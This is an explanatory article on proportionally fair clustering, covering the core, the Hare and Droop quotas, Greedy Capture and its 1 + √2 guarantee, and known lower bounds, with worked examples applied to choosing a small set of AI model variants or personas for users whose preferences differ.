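# Proportionally fair clustering and the choice of a small set of AI model variants

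## Users as points, model variants as centres

Proportionally fair clustering is a way of choosing a few options for a large population so that no sufficiently large group is left with options that suit it badly. Clustering sorts data points into groups, and in centroid clustering each group has a centre, a point that represents its members. In *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019) treated the points as people who want a centre close to them, and worked out what a large group of these people can demand. A city choosing where to put a handful of schools faces this problem. So does a moderator who can put only a few of the audience's questions to a speaker, an example from *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026). A company faces it too if it offers people with conflicting tastes more than one version of an AI system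 but fewer than one per person.

### Why several variants, and why only a few

The variants may be reward models, policies or personas. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives a score, which is higher for responses that people would like better. Developers fit it to comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A policy gives a language model's probability distribution over responses for each prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. A persona is a style and tone in which the model answers. OpenAI offers seven in ChatGPT (a default, plus Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical), and switching between them doesn't change the system's capabilities or safety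 rules.

A single reward model for everybody averages away their disagreements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each response any score, the standard training method ranks responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. A bland answer that nearly everyone can accept may therefore outrank one that a large minority loves and the rest dislike. If the policy is then strongly optimised against this reward model, a small gap in reward can become a large gap in how often the model gives each response.

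Training a separate model for each user would avoid the averaging, but Halpern and colleagues call this infeasible because one user supplies far too few comparisons. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) addresses the same dilemma with a compromise, dividing the people who give feedback into clusters and fitting a model to each cluster. Each separately trained variant also needs its own evaluation, because training on different preferences can change a model's behaviour in ways that tests of the other variants would miss.

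Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available are roughly proportional to the number of models. The company gives this as its reason for retiring old models, though it concedes that some users find a particular old model more useful or compelling than its more capable successors. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 for the same reason, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

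Personalising a model for each user loosens the limit somewhat when it takes little data and computation. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that place every user's reward function in a shared low-dimensional space, find the user's position from a handful of preferences, and specialise a common model with a small add-on. Some of these methods give each user a weighted blend of a few common reward models. Somebody still has to choose those few models, but clustering describes a different case, in which each user must take the nearest model on a menu.

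### The model

Let N be the set of n users and C the set of candidates, meaning the variants the provider could offer. C may be a short list of existing models, or every point in some space if the provider could build any variant. The provider selects a set X of at most k members of C. The clustering literature calls the users agents or data points and the selected variants centres.

A distance d(i, c) measures how badly variant c suits user i. Distances are never negative, they are the same in both directions, and they obey the triangle inequality: for any three points a, b and c, whether users or variants,

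d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c).

Much of the theory's power comes from the triangle inequality. If two users are 3 apart and a variant is at distance 4 from the first, its distance from the second must be between 1 and 7. So if a variant suits one user, there is a limit to how badly it can suit users near them. Whether people's preferences about AI behaviour satisfy this inequality is an empirical question.

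A user's loss is the distance to the nearest selected variant:

ℓᵢ(X) = min { d(i, c) : c in X }.

Treating users as points and model variants as centres assumes that each user ends up with the best-fitting variant on offer, that a second good variant adds nothing for someone who already has one, and that it makes no difference who else uses the same variant.

Three classical objectives turn the n losses into one number for the provider to minimise:

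- k-means minimises the sum of the squared losses, Σ ℓᵢ(X)².
- k-median minimises the sum of the losses, Σ ℓᵢ(X).
- k-center minimises the largest single loss, max ℓᵢ(X).

### Ninety users on a line

In this example, there are n = 90 users and k = 3 variants. Each user's preferences are a point on a line, and any point on the line is available as a variant. Thirty users are at 0, thirty at 10, fifteen at 1000 and fifteen at 2000.

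There are four occupied positions and three variants, so under k-means two neighbouring positions have to share. The total squared loss is lowest when the shared variant is at the average position of its users. If the users at 0 and 10 share, the variant goes to 5 and the total is 60 × 5² = 1,500. If those at 10 and 1000 share, it goes to 340 and the total is 9,801,000. If those at 1000 and 2000 share, it goes to 1500 and the total is 30 × 500² = 7,500,000. The first option has the lowest total, so k-means selects 5, 1000 and 2000, which gives sixty users one variant and the other thirty two.

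The other two objectives serve the sixty users no better. The k-median optimum also has variants at 1000 and 2000, and its third can be anywhere from 0 to 10. The k-means selection is also optimal for k-center.

The thirty users at 0 make up a third of the population, and there are three variants, so it seems natural that they should get to place one. A variant at 0 would cut each of their losses from 5 to 0. The thirty users at 10 have the same complaint.

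Suppose the provider selects 0, 10 and 1000 instead. Seventy-five users now have a loss of zero. Only the fifteen at 2000 could gain from a change, and a group needs thirty users to claim a variant, so no group large enough to make a claim has a shared complaint. The fifteen users at 2000 now have a loss of 1000 each, compared with zero under k-means.

| Selection | Loss at 0 | Loss at 10 | Loss at 1000 | Loss at 2000 | Sum of losses | Sum of squared losses |
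|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1000, 2000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 0, 10, 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 15,000 | 15,000,000 |
| 0, 10, 1500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 15,000 | 7,500,000 |

The last row is a second selection without a shared complaint. The thirty users at 1000 and 2000 could claim a variant if they agreed on one, but any move from 1500 that helps one half hurts the other. The same is true if the third variant is anywhere else between 1000 and 2000. Proportionality fixes the variants at 0 and 10, but the provider has to place the third by some other standard. Chen and colleagues propose using k-median as a secondary objective, with proportionality as a constraint. Here the k-median objective has the same value everywhere between 1000 and 2000, while k-means and k-center are both minimised at 1500.

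The proportional outcome may not be an improvement. It spares sixty people a loss of 5, but other users take on a loss of hundreds. If the numbers measure real dissatisfaction on a common scale, the k-means answer looks more humane than the proportional one. The case for proportionality is stronger when the scale is doubtful. Suppose one small group stays at 1000 and the other is a distance g beyond it. Making them share a variant adds 7.5 × g² to the total squared loss that k-means minimises. This is less than the 1,500 added when the sixty users at 0 and 10 share one only if g is below about 14. So under k-means, whether those sixty users get one variant or two depends on how far apart two other groups are. The proportional claim of the users at 0 doesn't depend on that distance, because it compares each user's present loss only with the same user's loss under the alternative.

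Chen and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a city that has two dense urban districts close together and a sprawling suburb far away. If the city minimises total distance, it builds two parks in the suburb and one for both districts to share. They also use a six-person version of the pattern (two people, two people, one and one) to prove that a selection without shared complaints can be worse than the k-means, k-median or k-center optimum by an arbitrarily large factor. Moving the users at 2000 further out has that effect here. Chen and colleagues list robustness to outliers among the advantages of proportionality, because a few eccentric points cannot claim a centre. The fifteen users at 2000 are such outliers, so for them this robustness is a disadvantage.

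### How large a group must be

The threshold of thirty in the example is n/k, the Hare quota, which Thomas Hare proposed for the single transferable vote. Under this quota, each 1/k of the electorate controls one of the k seats. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, point out that the quota demands very little when k is small. Suppose the provider can offer one variant to 90 users, 50 of them at 0 and 40 at 10. The Hare quota is then all 90 users, so the provider may put the variant at 10, and the majority at 0 has no claim against that choice.

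The Droop quota is the smallest whole number of users greater than n/(k + 1), which is ⌊n/(k + 1)⌋ + 1. With one variant, it is a strict majority, 46 of the 90 users, so the 50 users at 0 are enough to require that the variant be placed there. With three variants, it is 23, compared with a Hare quota of 30. Elections in Australia, Ireland and Malta use the Droop quota.

With any lower quota, more groups could have a claim to a variant than there are variants. Four separate groups of 23 would need 92 users, so 90 users can form at most three such groups, one for each variant. The quota has to be more than a quarter of the users because 88 users, for example, could form four groups of exactly 22, far apart, with only three variants to divide between them. The Droop quota is the smaller of the two quotas, so it gives more groups a claim and sets a stricter requirement for the provider. In the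 example on the line, the two quotas agree, since the groups at 0 and 10 meet both and the fifteen users at 2000 meet neither.

OpenAI (2026) withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company had removed the model once before and brought it back after some paying subscribers objected, partly because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. By the final withdrawal, 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. Under either quota, a group of that size has a claim only if the provider offers at least 1,000 variants. The figure probably understates the group because it counts only people who selected an old model. The number whom GPT-4o would have suited better than its replacement may be much larger.

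Much work on fair clustering starts from demographic labels such as gender. Its best-known requirement is that each cluster contain the labelled groups in roughly the same ratio as the whole population. *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* (Kellerhals and Peters, 2023) describes the proportional approach, which ignores labels and gives any group of n/k people a claim to a different centre if all of them would be better off with it.

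### When a group would rather have its own system

Members of a group that finds an existing system serves it badly need not wait for the provider. They might "pool their resources and create their own system", as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. The paper compares the situation to that of friends who cannot agree on a restaurant. If the disagreement is serious, it can make sense for them to split up and eat separately. The split can come before anyone gives feedback, as when each country builds a system from its own citizens' judgments, or it can be based on the feedback itself.

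Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, read this as a proposal that "core-like deviations" can guide decisions to build several AI systems for different subgroups. A deviation here is a move by a group whose members would all do better by leaving with their share of the resources. This reading is firmer than the original, in which Conitzer and colleagues do not use the word "deviation". They note that cooperative game theory touches on such questions, but they give no test for when a split is justified. The clustering model does provide a test, which a group passes if it meets the quota and all its members prefer some other variant to those selected. The thirty users at 0 pass it when the provider has selected 5, 1000 and 2000.

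When a group pays for its own system, it adds one to those that exist, and nobody else loses a variant. Under a fixed budget of k, a variant for one group replaces another, which is how the fifteen users at 2000 lost theirs. Conitzer and colleagues list several drawbacks of separate systems. They may divide people unnecessarily. They may be unworkable where one institution has to act for everybody, as when a national government adopts a single system that affects all its citizens. Systems with different goals may also conflict when they interact. The distance model leaves out all of these drawbacks, because it assumes that an extra variant can only lower people's losses.

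## The core: no large group can agree on a better variant

The thirty users at 0 had a claim against the selection 5, 1000 and 2000 because they met the quota and all preferred the same unchosen variant. The core consists of the selections against which no group has such a claim. Sometimes there are no such selections, so the theory mostly works with a looser version, the α-core, in which small improvements don't count. For a number α of at least 1, a selection X is in the α-core if there is no group S of users and no variant y in C such that S meets the quota and

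α · d(i, y) < ℓᵢ(X) for every user i in S.

If such a pair exists, S and y form a blocking coalition. With α = 1, any improvement counts, and the selections without a blocking coalition make up the exact core. With α = 2, a group can block only if the new variant would more than halve every member's loss. This definition uses the Hare quota, n/k, and replacing it with the Droop quota gives the α-Droop core.

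Chen and colleagues introduced this condition and called it proportionality. The word "core" comes from cooperative game theory, where it describes outcomes that no group of players could improve on by leaving together.

### Why the definition takes this form

Because every member has to gain, nobody needs to weigh one member's gain against another's loss. If one member gains nothing, the others still have a claim as long as they meet the quota without that person.

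A blocking group proposes only one variant, even if it is large enough to claim two or three. Chen and colleagues point out that letting it propose more would not rule out any additional selections. Suppose a group of r quotas could name r variants that would leave every member better off. If each member is assigned to the nearest of the r, at least one variant receives a full quota of members, who could have blocked the selection with that variant alone. This argument assumes that users care only about their nearest variant. Applied to all n users and k new variants, it also shows that no other selection can be better for every user than one in the exact core.

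Gains are ratios, so the provider needs no unit of dissatisfaction. Doubling every distance leaves the core unchanged. So does stretching each user's distances by a different factor, because each inequality contains only one user's distances. A user who overstates every distance tenfold gains no extra influence over the test. (Uneven stretching can break the triangle inequality, however, and the theorems that guarantee a selection in the α-core depend on it.)

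### Auditing a selection

Checking whether a selection is in the α-core only requires counting, for each unchosen variant y, the users who would be more than α times closer to y than to their present variant. These users form the largest possible coalition for y, so there is no need to search through all possible groups. The selection is in the α-core if the count falls short of the quota for every y, and outside it otherwise.

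The same procedure finds the smallest α that a selection satisfies. For each unchosen variant y, it computes every user's ratio ℓᵢ(X)/d(i, y), sorts the ratios from largest to smallest, and takes the one in position q, where q is the quota in whole users. The smallest α is the largest of these values over all y, or 1 if they are all below 1. With m candidate variants, the work grows in proportion to (k + m) × n.

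Suppose the provider in the ninety-user example can build variants only at 1, 5, 1000 and 2000, and selects those at 5, 1000 and 2000. The thirty users at 0 have a loss of 5 and would have a loss of 1 with the unchosen variant, so their ratio is 5. The users at 10 have a ratio of 5/9, and everyone else has a loss of zero. The thirtieth-largest ratio is 5, so the selection is in the 5-core but not in the α-core for any smaller α. If the provider could also build a variant at 0, the ratio for the users there would be infinite, and the selection would not be in the α-core for any α.

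Chen and colleagues audited k-means in this way. On measurements of iris flowers, k-means always found a selection in the exact core. On records of network traffic, the smallest α it satisfied was roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times higher than for an algorithm that searched for the core directly. Chen and colleagues suspect that outliers in the traffic data caused the gap.

A provider with millions of users can audit a random sample. The sample size that Chen and colleagues derive grows in proportion to (k³/ε²) × log(m/δ), where δ is the accepted probability of a wrong result and ε is a margin on the quota. It doesn't depend on the total number of users. If a selection passes on the sample, no group of users in the full population with at least 1 + ε times the quota can block it. The sample is valid for every possible selection at once, so the provider can use it both to choose the variants and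 to check them.

The data requirement is harder to meet, because the audit uses each sampled user's distance to variants that the provider doesn't offer. The user may never have tried those variants, so somebody has to predict the distances.

### When every selection has a blocking coalition

Take three users and three variants, P, Q and R, with these distances:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
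| User 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| User 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| User 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If the three users have only P, users 1 and 2 could both halve their losses by moving to Q. If they have only Q, users 2 and 3 could halve theirs by moving to R. If they have only R, users 3 and 1 could halve theirs by moving to P. One majority therefore prefers Q to P, another R to Q, and a third P to R, which is known in voting theory as a Condorcet cycle.

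Under the Hare quota with k = 1, a coalition needs all three of these users, and they never agree on a move, so they alone do not make the core empty. Chen and colleagues therefore place two copies of such a cycle very far apart and set k = 3, which gives six users and a quota of two. With only three variants to share, one copy gets at most one variant. Two of its three users can then each cut their losses by a factor of at least 2, so the α-core is empty for every α below 2. At α = 2 it is not empty, because a coalition would have to more than halve its members' losses.

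A cycle of three variants can't produce a factor above 2, and the proof by Cookson and colleagues shows where the triangle inequality comes in. Suppose that, for some α, a majority would be more than α times closer to Q than to P, and likewise to R than to Q and to P than to R. Any two majorities share a member. Let u be a user who would make both the move from P to Q and the move from Q to R, and let a = d(u, Q). Then d(u, P) is more than αa, and d(u, R) is less than a/α. Let v be a user who would make both the move from Q to R and the move from R to P, and let b = d(v, R). Then d(v, P) is less than b/α. Going from u to P by way of R and v gives

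αa < d(u, P) ≤ d(u, R) + d(v, R) + d(v, P) < a/α + b + b/α,

which simplifies to (α − 1)a < b. The same step from b leads to a third distance, and one more step leads back to a. Together the three inequalities give (α − 1)³ < 1, so α is below 2. Without the triangle inequality, the distances 2, 1 and 4 could become 10, 1 and 100. Two of the three users would then always be at least ten times further from their variant than they need be, and larger numbers would make the factor as large as one likes.

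*Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited* (Micha and Shah, 2020) shows that the core can be empty even when a variant can be placed anywhere in the plane. Six users sit at the corners of two distant equilateral triangles with sides of length 1. With k = 3, one triangle again has at most one variant. The distances from its three corners to any point add up to at least √3, so the two largest add up to at least 2/√3. The two users with those distances can choose a point on the side between them that divides it in proportion to their present distances. Their new distances add up to 1, so each user's distance falls by a factor of at least 2/√3, about 1.155. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each axis, or the largest of those differences, Micha and Shah find examples with a factor of 1.4. They also show that deciding whether the exact core is empty is NP-hard in Euclidean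 space of two or more dimensions, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

The exact core is never empty on a line. Micha and Shah number the users from left to right and place a variant at every (n/k)-th one. Fewer than n/k users lie strictly between two neighbouring variants, and only those users can be closer to a new variant placed in that gap. For the ninety users, this puts the variants at 0, 10 and 2000. The exact core is also never empty on a tree if users and variants sit on its nodes, every node is available as a variant, and distance is path length.

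Elections in which voters only approve or disapprove of candidates avoid the problem too. In *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved that the exact core is never empty if each voter wants as many approved candidates on the committee as possible. With one seat, majority moves can't form a cycle, because if a majority approves of Q but not of P, then Q has more approvals than P, and so every move from one candidate to the next increases the number of approvals. The result holds for committees of every size and under both quotas. A provider could use it by asking users only which variants are acceptable, but would then be treating a second acceptable variant as a gain for someone who needs only one.

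### From a majority to a quota of n/k

With a single variant, the Droop quota is a strict majority, and researchers in spatial voting had separately studied this case. They call a point p a β-plurality point, for some β of at most 1, if for every rival point q at least half of the users satisfy β · d(i, p) ≤ d(i, q). When β = 1, such a point is a Condorcet winner, an option that no majority would give up for another. Kellerhals and Peters (2025), in *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion*, show that p is a β-plurality point exactly when offering p alone is in the 1/β-Droop core. If the condition fails, then for some rival q more than half of the users have d(i, q) < β · d(i, p), and dividing by β gives the inequality for a blocking coalition with α = 1/β. In the plane the best possible β is √3/2, so the triangle's factor of 2/√3 is the exact threshold for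 one variant.

Cookson and colleagues proved that a lower bound for a majority choosing one variant is also a lower bound for the Hare quota. Start from any example with n users and k variants in which the α-Droop core is empty. Let q be the Droop quota in whole users, so that q(k + 1) is greater than n. Then:

1. Make q copies of the example, very far apart, and let the provider select n variants in total.
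2. There are now nq users. The Hare quota is nq/n = q, the same number of people as the Droop quota in the original.
3. If every copy received at least k + 1 variants, the total would be at least q(k + 1), which is more than n. So some copy receives at most k.
4. That copy has a blocking coalition of at least q users, and they meet the Hare quota.

The example of three users with P, Q and R has n = 3, k = 1 and q = 2. The recipe gives two copies and three variants, which is the construction of Chen and colleagues. The other direction is immediate, because any group that meets the Hare quota also meets the Droop quota. So in general spaces, the smallest α that works for every collection of users is the same under both quotas, though for a particular collection the stricter Droop quota can rule out selections that the Hare quota allows.

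### The search for worse cycles

The reduction lets Cookson and colleagues look for bad examples in the case where a majority chooses one variant. They draw an arrow from variant x to variant y when a strict majority is more than α times closer to y than to x. A variant with no outgoing arrow is in the α-Droop core. If every variant has an outgoing arrow, following the arrows eventually leads to a cycle. They can then keep only the variants on the shortest cycle, because an arrow depends only on the distances to the two variants it joins.

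The number of users can also be reduced. Let each user have a weight, equal to the share of the population at that point. For each of the m arrows in a cycle of m variants, the users who would make that move must have more than half the weight. Minimising the total weight under these m constraints is a linear program, and such a program has an optimal solution with at most m positive weights. So m weighted users are enough.

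What remains is small enough for a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each user and each arrow, a variable equal to 0 or 1 records whether the user belongs to that majority, which makes m² such variables. The distances and weights can vary continuously. For a fixed α, the computer determines whether any values satisfy all the constraints, and repeating this for different α narrows down the threshold. Cookson and colleagues then proved the thresholds directly for three to six variants:

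| Variants available (m) | Limit for a cycle through all m | Smallest α that always works for one variant under the Droop quota |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.8393 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.0775 | 2.0775 |
| 6 | 2.1019 | 2.1019 |

A cycle of four is less severe than a cycle of three, so the worst case with four variants is a three-cycle plus a remote variant that nobody wants. The worst cases with five and six variants each need only nine users, with five of the nine favouring each move. Making copies of either case gives a Hare example with 45 users, nine variants to select and a quota of five.

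The program became too slow beyond six variants. Cookson and colleagues then decided by hand which users should belong to which majority, which left the computer the much easier problem of finding the distances. A pattern with 37 variants and 37 weighted users gave an example in which the core is empty for every α below 2.1508. This raised the general lower bound from 2, where it had stood since 2019. The method doesn't show that 2.1508 is the limit, since another pattern might give a higher bound.

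The Greedy Capture algorithm always finds a selection in the (1 + √2)-core, and 1 + √2 is about 2.4142. In August 2026, the smallest factor that can always be guaranteed was therefore known to lie between 2.1508 and 2.4142. Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026), in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space*, call closing this gap the largest open theoretical question about the core in clustering. They settled the case in which every user's own point is an available variant, where the factor is 2. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have narrowed the gap for the general case.

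These are worst cases. On the medical records of 768 diabetes patients, the local search used by Chen and colleagues always found a selection that satisfied the condition with α below 1.01.

### What the definition ignores

A group below the quota has no claim, however badly the selection serves it. Suppose 90 users form three groups of 29 and one group of 3, all equally far apart, and each available variant suits one group perfectly. With k = 3 the Hare quota is 30, which no group meets. The provider could choose three near-identical variants for the group of 3, and the selection would be in the exact core despite leaving 87 people unserved. The Droop quota is 23, so each group of 29 has a claim and the selection is ruled out. Chen and colleagues describe a less extreme case, with two variants to choose and two clear clusters containing 40% and 60% of the users. Putting both variants in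 the larger cluster can satisfy the Hare version, although one variant for each cluster would also satisfy it and serve people far better. The Droop quota is just over a third of the users in this case, so the smaller cluster has a claim, but a cluster of 30% would not.

Requiring every member of a group to gain can rule out a strong complaint. If a new variant would cut the losses of 29 users from 1000 to 1 but leave a thirtieth user's loss unchanged, the group doesn't meet a quota of thirty. At larger α, a user can gain and still not count toward the quota. At α = 2, for example, a thirtieth user whose loss would fall from 1000 to 500 doesn't count. The best known guarantee in general spaces is α = 2.4142, and a selection can satisfy it even when one unchosen variant would halve the loss of every member of a very large group. For a provider, the audited α of the actual selection is therefore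 more informative than the worst-case theorem.

Ratios also hide the size of the losses. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 1000 to 500, though users might not notice the smaller one. When users are very close to a variant, tiny errors in the estimated distances can produce enormous ratios and a blocking coalition that doesn't exist. A provider could ignore improvements below some fixed amount, but would then need a common unit of dissatisfaction, which ratios make unnecessary.

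With only one variant, the core does limit the total loss. Kellerhals and Peters show that a variant p in the α-Droop core has a total loss of at most 2α + 1 times the minimum. For any other variant q, at least half of the users are at most α times as far from p as from q. By the triangle inequality, p and q are then at most (α + 1) · d(i, q) apart for every user i in this group. Each remaining user is further from p than from q by at most the distance between p and q. Pairing each of them with a different user from the first group and adding up the losses gives the bound. However, a low total loss doesn't put a variant in the core. If 49 users are at 0 and 51 at 1, a variant at 0 has a total loss of 51 against a minimum of 49, yet the majority at 1 blocks it for every α.

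With several variants there is no such limit. In the ninety-user example, moving the users at 2000 further out raises the total loss of every selection in the core, but the minimum possible total loss stays at 300.

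## Greedy Capture and its guarantee

An audit can show that a selection has a blocking coalition, but the provider still needs a way to find a selection that has none, or only a mild one. Chen and colleagues supplied one together with their definition of the core. Their algorithm, Greedy Capture, grows a ball around every candidate variant at the same speed. It opens a variant (adds it to the selection) as soon as that variant's ball contains a quota of users whom no open variant has served yet. Let q be the Hare quota n/k, rounded up to a whole number. The algorithm then runs as follows:

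1. Start with radius 0, no open variants and n unserved users.
2. Increase the radius, which is the same for all balls at any moment.
3. When the ball around an open variant reaches an unserved user, mark that user as served.
4. When the ball around an unopened variant contains at least q unserved users, open the variant and mark those users as served. Break ties by any rule.
5. Stop when no unserved users remain. Each user then takes the nearest open variant, which may not be the one whose ball got there first.

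Greedy Capture never opens more than k variants. Each opening uses up at least q users, and no user counts toward two openings, so k + 1 openings would need at least (k + 1) × n/k users, which is more than n.

In practice, a program can simulate the growing radius by sorting the distances between users and variants and working through them in order, because nothing happens while the radius is between two consecutive distances. With m candidate variants and n users there are m × n distances, and the running time grows roughly in proportion to that number. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 users that means ten million distances, which is a small computation. Determining the distances is likely to take far more work than running the algorithm.

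### Twelve users on a line

Suppose twelve users are at positions 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9.5, 10 and 10, and we must choose three variants, so the quota is four. Variants are available only at the users' positions, and the lower position wins a tie.

| Radius | Variant opened | Users served | Users left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9, 9.5, 10, 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 4 |
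| 2 | 5 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 |

At radius 0.5 no other ball contains more than three users. At radius 1 the balls around 0.5 and 1 both contain the four users on the left, and the tie goes to 0.5. The same happens with 5 and 6 at radius 2. The users who are closest together get their variant first, and the most scattered group gets one only when the radius is four times as large.

We can check the selection 0.5, 5 and 9.5 by counting, for each unchosen position, the users who are closer to it than to any chosen one. The highest count is two, which occurs at 1 (the users at 1 and 1.5), 6 (the users at 6 and 7) and 10 (the two users at 10). A coalition needs four users, so the selection is in the exact core. The Droop quota is also four here, so the selection also satisfies the stricter version of the core.

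In this example, proportionality does not increase the total squared loss. Greedy Capture's selection has a total of 8.25, and no other three of the users' positions give a lower one. The method that Micha and Shah use for a line places a variant at every fourth user, which selects 1.5, 7 and 10. That selection is also in the exact core, but its squared losses add up to 16 because the method puts each variant at the edge of its group. Greedy Capture tends to open variants near the middle of a group, since a ball around the middle is the first to cover everybody.

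### Proof of the factor 1 + √2

Greedy Capture guarantees a selection in the (1 + √2)-core for any users and candidates, as long as the distances obey the triangle inequality. It may not find a selection in the exact core, even when there is one.

Suppose the algorithm has finished and a coalition S of at least q users would all prefer an unchosen variant y. Let f be the member of S furthest from y, and let r be the distance from f to y. When the radius reached r, the ball around y covered all of S. If every member had been unserved then, the algorithm would have opened y, so the ball around some open variant x must already have reached a member. Let i be the first member it reached. Then d(i, x) is at most r.

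If user i moves to y, the loss falls by a factor of at most

d(i, x) / d(i, y) ≤ r / d(i, y).

User f can't be very far from x either, because there is a route from f to x by way of y and i:

d(f, x) ≤ d(f, y) + d(y, i) + d(i, x) ≤ r + d(i, y) + r.

The distance from f to y is r, so moving to y reduces this user's loss by a factor of at most

2 + d(i, y) / r.

As i gets closer to y, the bound on i's gain rises and the bound on f's gain falls. Suppose r is 1. If i is at distance 0.5 from y, then i gains at most a factor of 2 and f at most 2.5. If i is at distance 0.25, the bounds are 4 and 2.25. In general, if z = r / d(i, y), the bounds are z for i and 2 + 1/z for f. The smaller bound is largest when the two are equal. Then z² = 2z + 1, which gives z = 1 + √2, or about 2.4142. At least one of the two users therefore gains no more than this factor, but a blocking coalition for α = 1 + √2 would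 need every member to gain more.

The size of the quota matters only in the step where the algorithm would have opened y. Kellerhals and Peters point out that the proof therefore works for any whole-number quota above n/(k + 1), since the algorithm still opens at most k variants. This includes the Droop quota, so a provider can get the stricter guarantee with the same factor.

No better analysis could lower the factor for Greedy Capture in general, because Chen and colleagues give an example that comes arbitrarily close to it. A slightly rounded version fits on a line, with three users at −1, 0.42 and 2.4 and variants available at 0 and 1.41. A copy of these users and variants lies very far away, and the provider can choose three variants for the six users, so the quota is two. The algorithm opens the variant at 1.41 because the ball around it reaches the users at 0.42 and 2.4 at radius 0.99,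 just before the ball around 0 would reach the users at −1 and 0.42 at radius 1. This leaves only the user at −1, which is too few to meet the quota. But the variant at 0 would cut the losses of the users at −1 and 0.42 by factors of 2.41 and 2.36.

Opening the variant at 0 in both copies would have given a solution in the exact core. Greedy Capture misses it because it permanently commits the user at 0.42 to the first pair that forms. For the general problem, though, nobody has found an algorithm with a better guarantee, and Cookson and colleagues showed that no factor below 2.1508 is always possible.

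### Filling unused places

In the last example Greedy Capture opens only two of its three variants. The ninety-user example (thirty users at 0, thirty at 10 and fifteen each at 1000 and 2000, with k = 3) shows how much this can matter. If every point on the line is available, the algorithm opens 0 and 10 at radius 0 and then 1500 at radius 500. If variants are available only at the four occupied positions, 0 and 10 open as before, and at radius 990 the ball around 10 reaches the fifteen users at 1000. The ball around 1000 would cover all thirty remaining users at radius 1000, but by then half of them count as served, so the algorithm never opens a third variant. The users at 1000 have a loss of 990, and those at 2000 have a loss of 1990.

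This selection still satisfies the guarantee. The thirty users would all prefer a variant at 1000, but those at 2000 would reduce their loss only from 1990 to 1000, a factor of 1.99. A provider who used the algorithm's output without changes would needlessly leave a third of the users badly served.

Adding a variant never increases anyone's loss, so the provider can fill spare places with any variants without weakening the guarantee. One simple option is to add the variant that reduces the total loss most. In this example that is 2000, which does slightly better than 1000, and adding either one puts the selection in the exact core. The provider could also audit the selection and add the variant with the largest blocking ratio, which here is 1000.

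Another way is to stop growing a ball once its variant opens. The proof still works, because it needs only that the ball around x had reached user i by radius r. Under this rule, the users at 1000 remain unserved until radius 1000. The balls around 1000 and 2000 then both contain all thirty, and the algorithm opens 1000. Any users left over at the end, always fewer than a quota, take the nearest open variant.

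Lowering the quota may also help. The argument of Kellerhals and Peters holds for any quota at which the algorithm opens no more than k variants, so a provider could keep lowering the quota until all k places are filled. This fails in the ninety-user example, because every quota from 16 to 30 opens only two positions and a quota of 15 opens all four, which is more than k.

In some examples, Greedy Capture's result stays bad however the provider fills the remaining places. Micha and Shah describe five groups of nine users, far apart, with k = 9 and a quota of five. Greedy Capture opens one variant in each group, but five of the group's nine users prefer the same alternative. Only four places remain, so at least one group gets no second variant, and the five users in that group would gain by a factor close to 1 + √2 from switching to their alternative.

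### Straight-line distance

Micha and Shah proved that Greedy Capture's factor falls from 1 + √2 to 2 if distances are Euclidean (ordinary straight-line distances) and every point of the space is available as a variant. Their argument uses a fact about the circles of Apollonius. For any α above 1, the points that are at least α times closer to y than to x fill a ball whose centre lies beyond y, on the side away from x.

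On a line with x at 0 and y at 3, the points at least twice as close to y as to x run from 2 to 6. A ball of radius 2 around 4 covers them all, whereas a ball around y needs radius 3. Since 4 is itself a possible variant, Greedy Capture would open it, or serve some member of the coalition first, before the ball around y grew large enough to cover the whole coalition.

In general, if D is the distance from x to y, the ball has radius αD/(α² − 1). So if a coalition gains by more than α, the distance from its first served member i to x is at most αD/(α² − 1). The triangle inequality also gives

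D ≤ d(i, x) + d(i, y) < (1 + 1/α) · d(i, x).

Putting the two together yields 1 < 1/(α − 1), so α is below 2.

A provider who chooses from a shortlist of existing models doesn't meet the condition on the candidates, because they can't add a variant at 4 where the proof uses one. The three-user example above uses straight-line distances and a fixed set of variants, and its factor is close to 1 + √2. The five groups of Micha and Shah also fit on a line, and Greedy Capture doesn't reach 2 there even though variants are available at the users' own positions. Cookson and colleagues needed a different method to reach 2 in that case. Greedy Capture's factor also stays at 1 + √2 if distance is the sum of the differences along each axis, or the largest of them, even when every point is available.

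Allowing every point also makes the algorithm hard to run, because it would have to grow infinitely many balls. Greedy Capture first opens the variant at the centre of the smallest ball containing a quota of users. Finding this ball is NP-hard if the number of dimensions can grow with the problem, but can be done in polynomial time for any fixed number of dimensions. Micha and Shah instead use a known approximation that finds a ball at most slightly larger than the smallest one. Using it at each step gives a selection in the (2 + ε)-core in polynomial time, for any fixed ε above 0.

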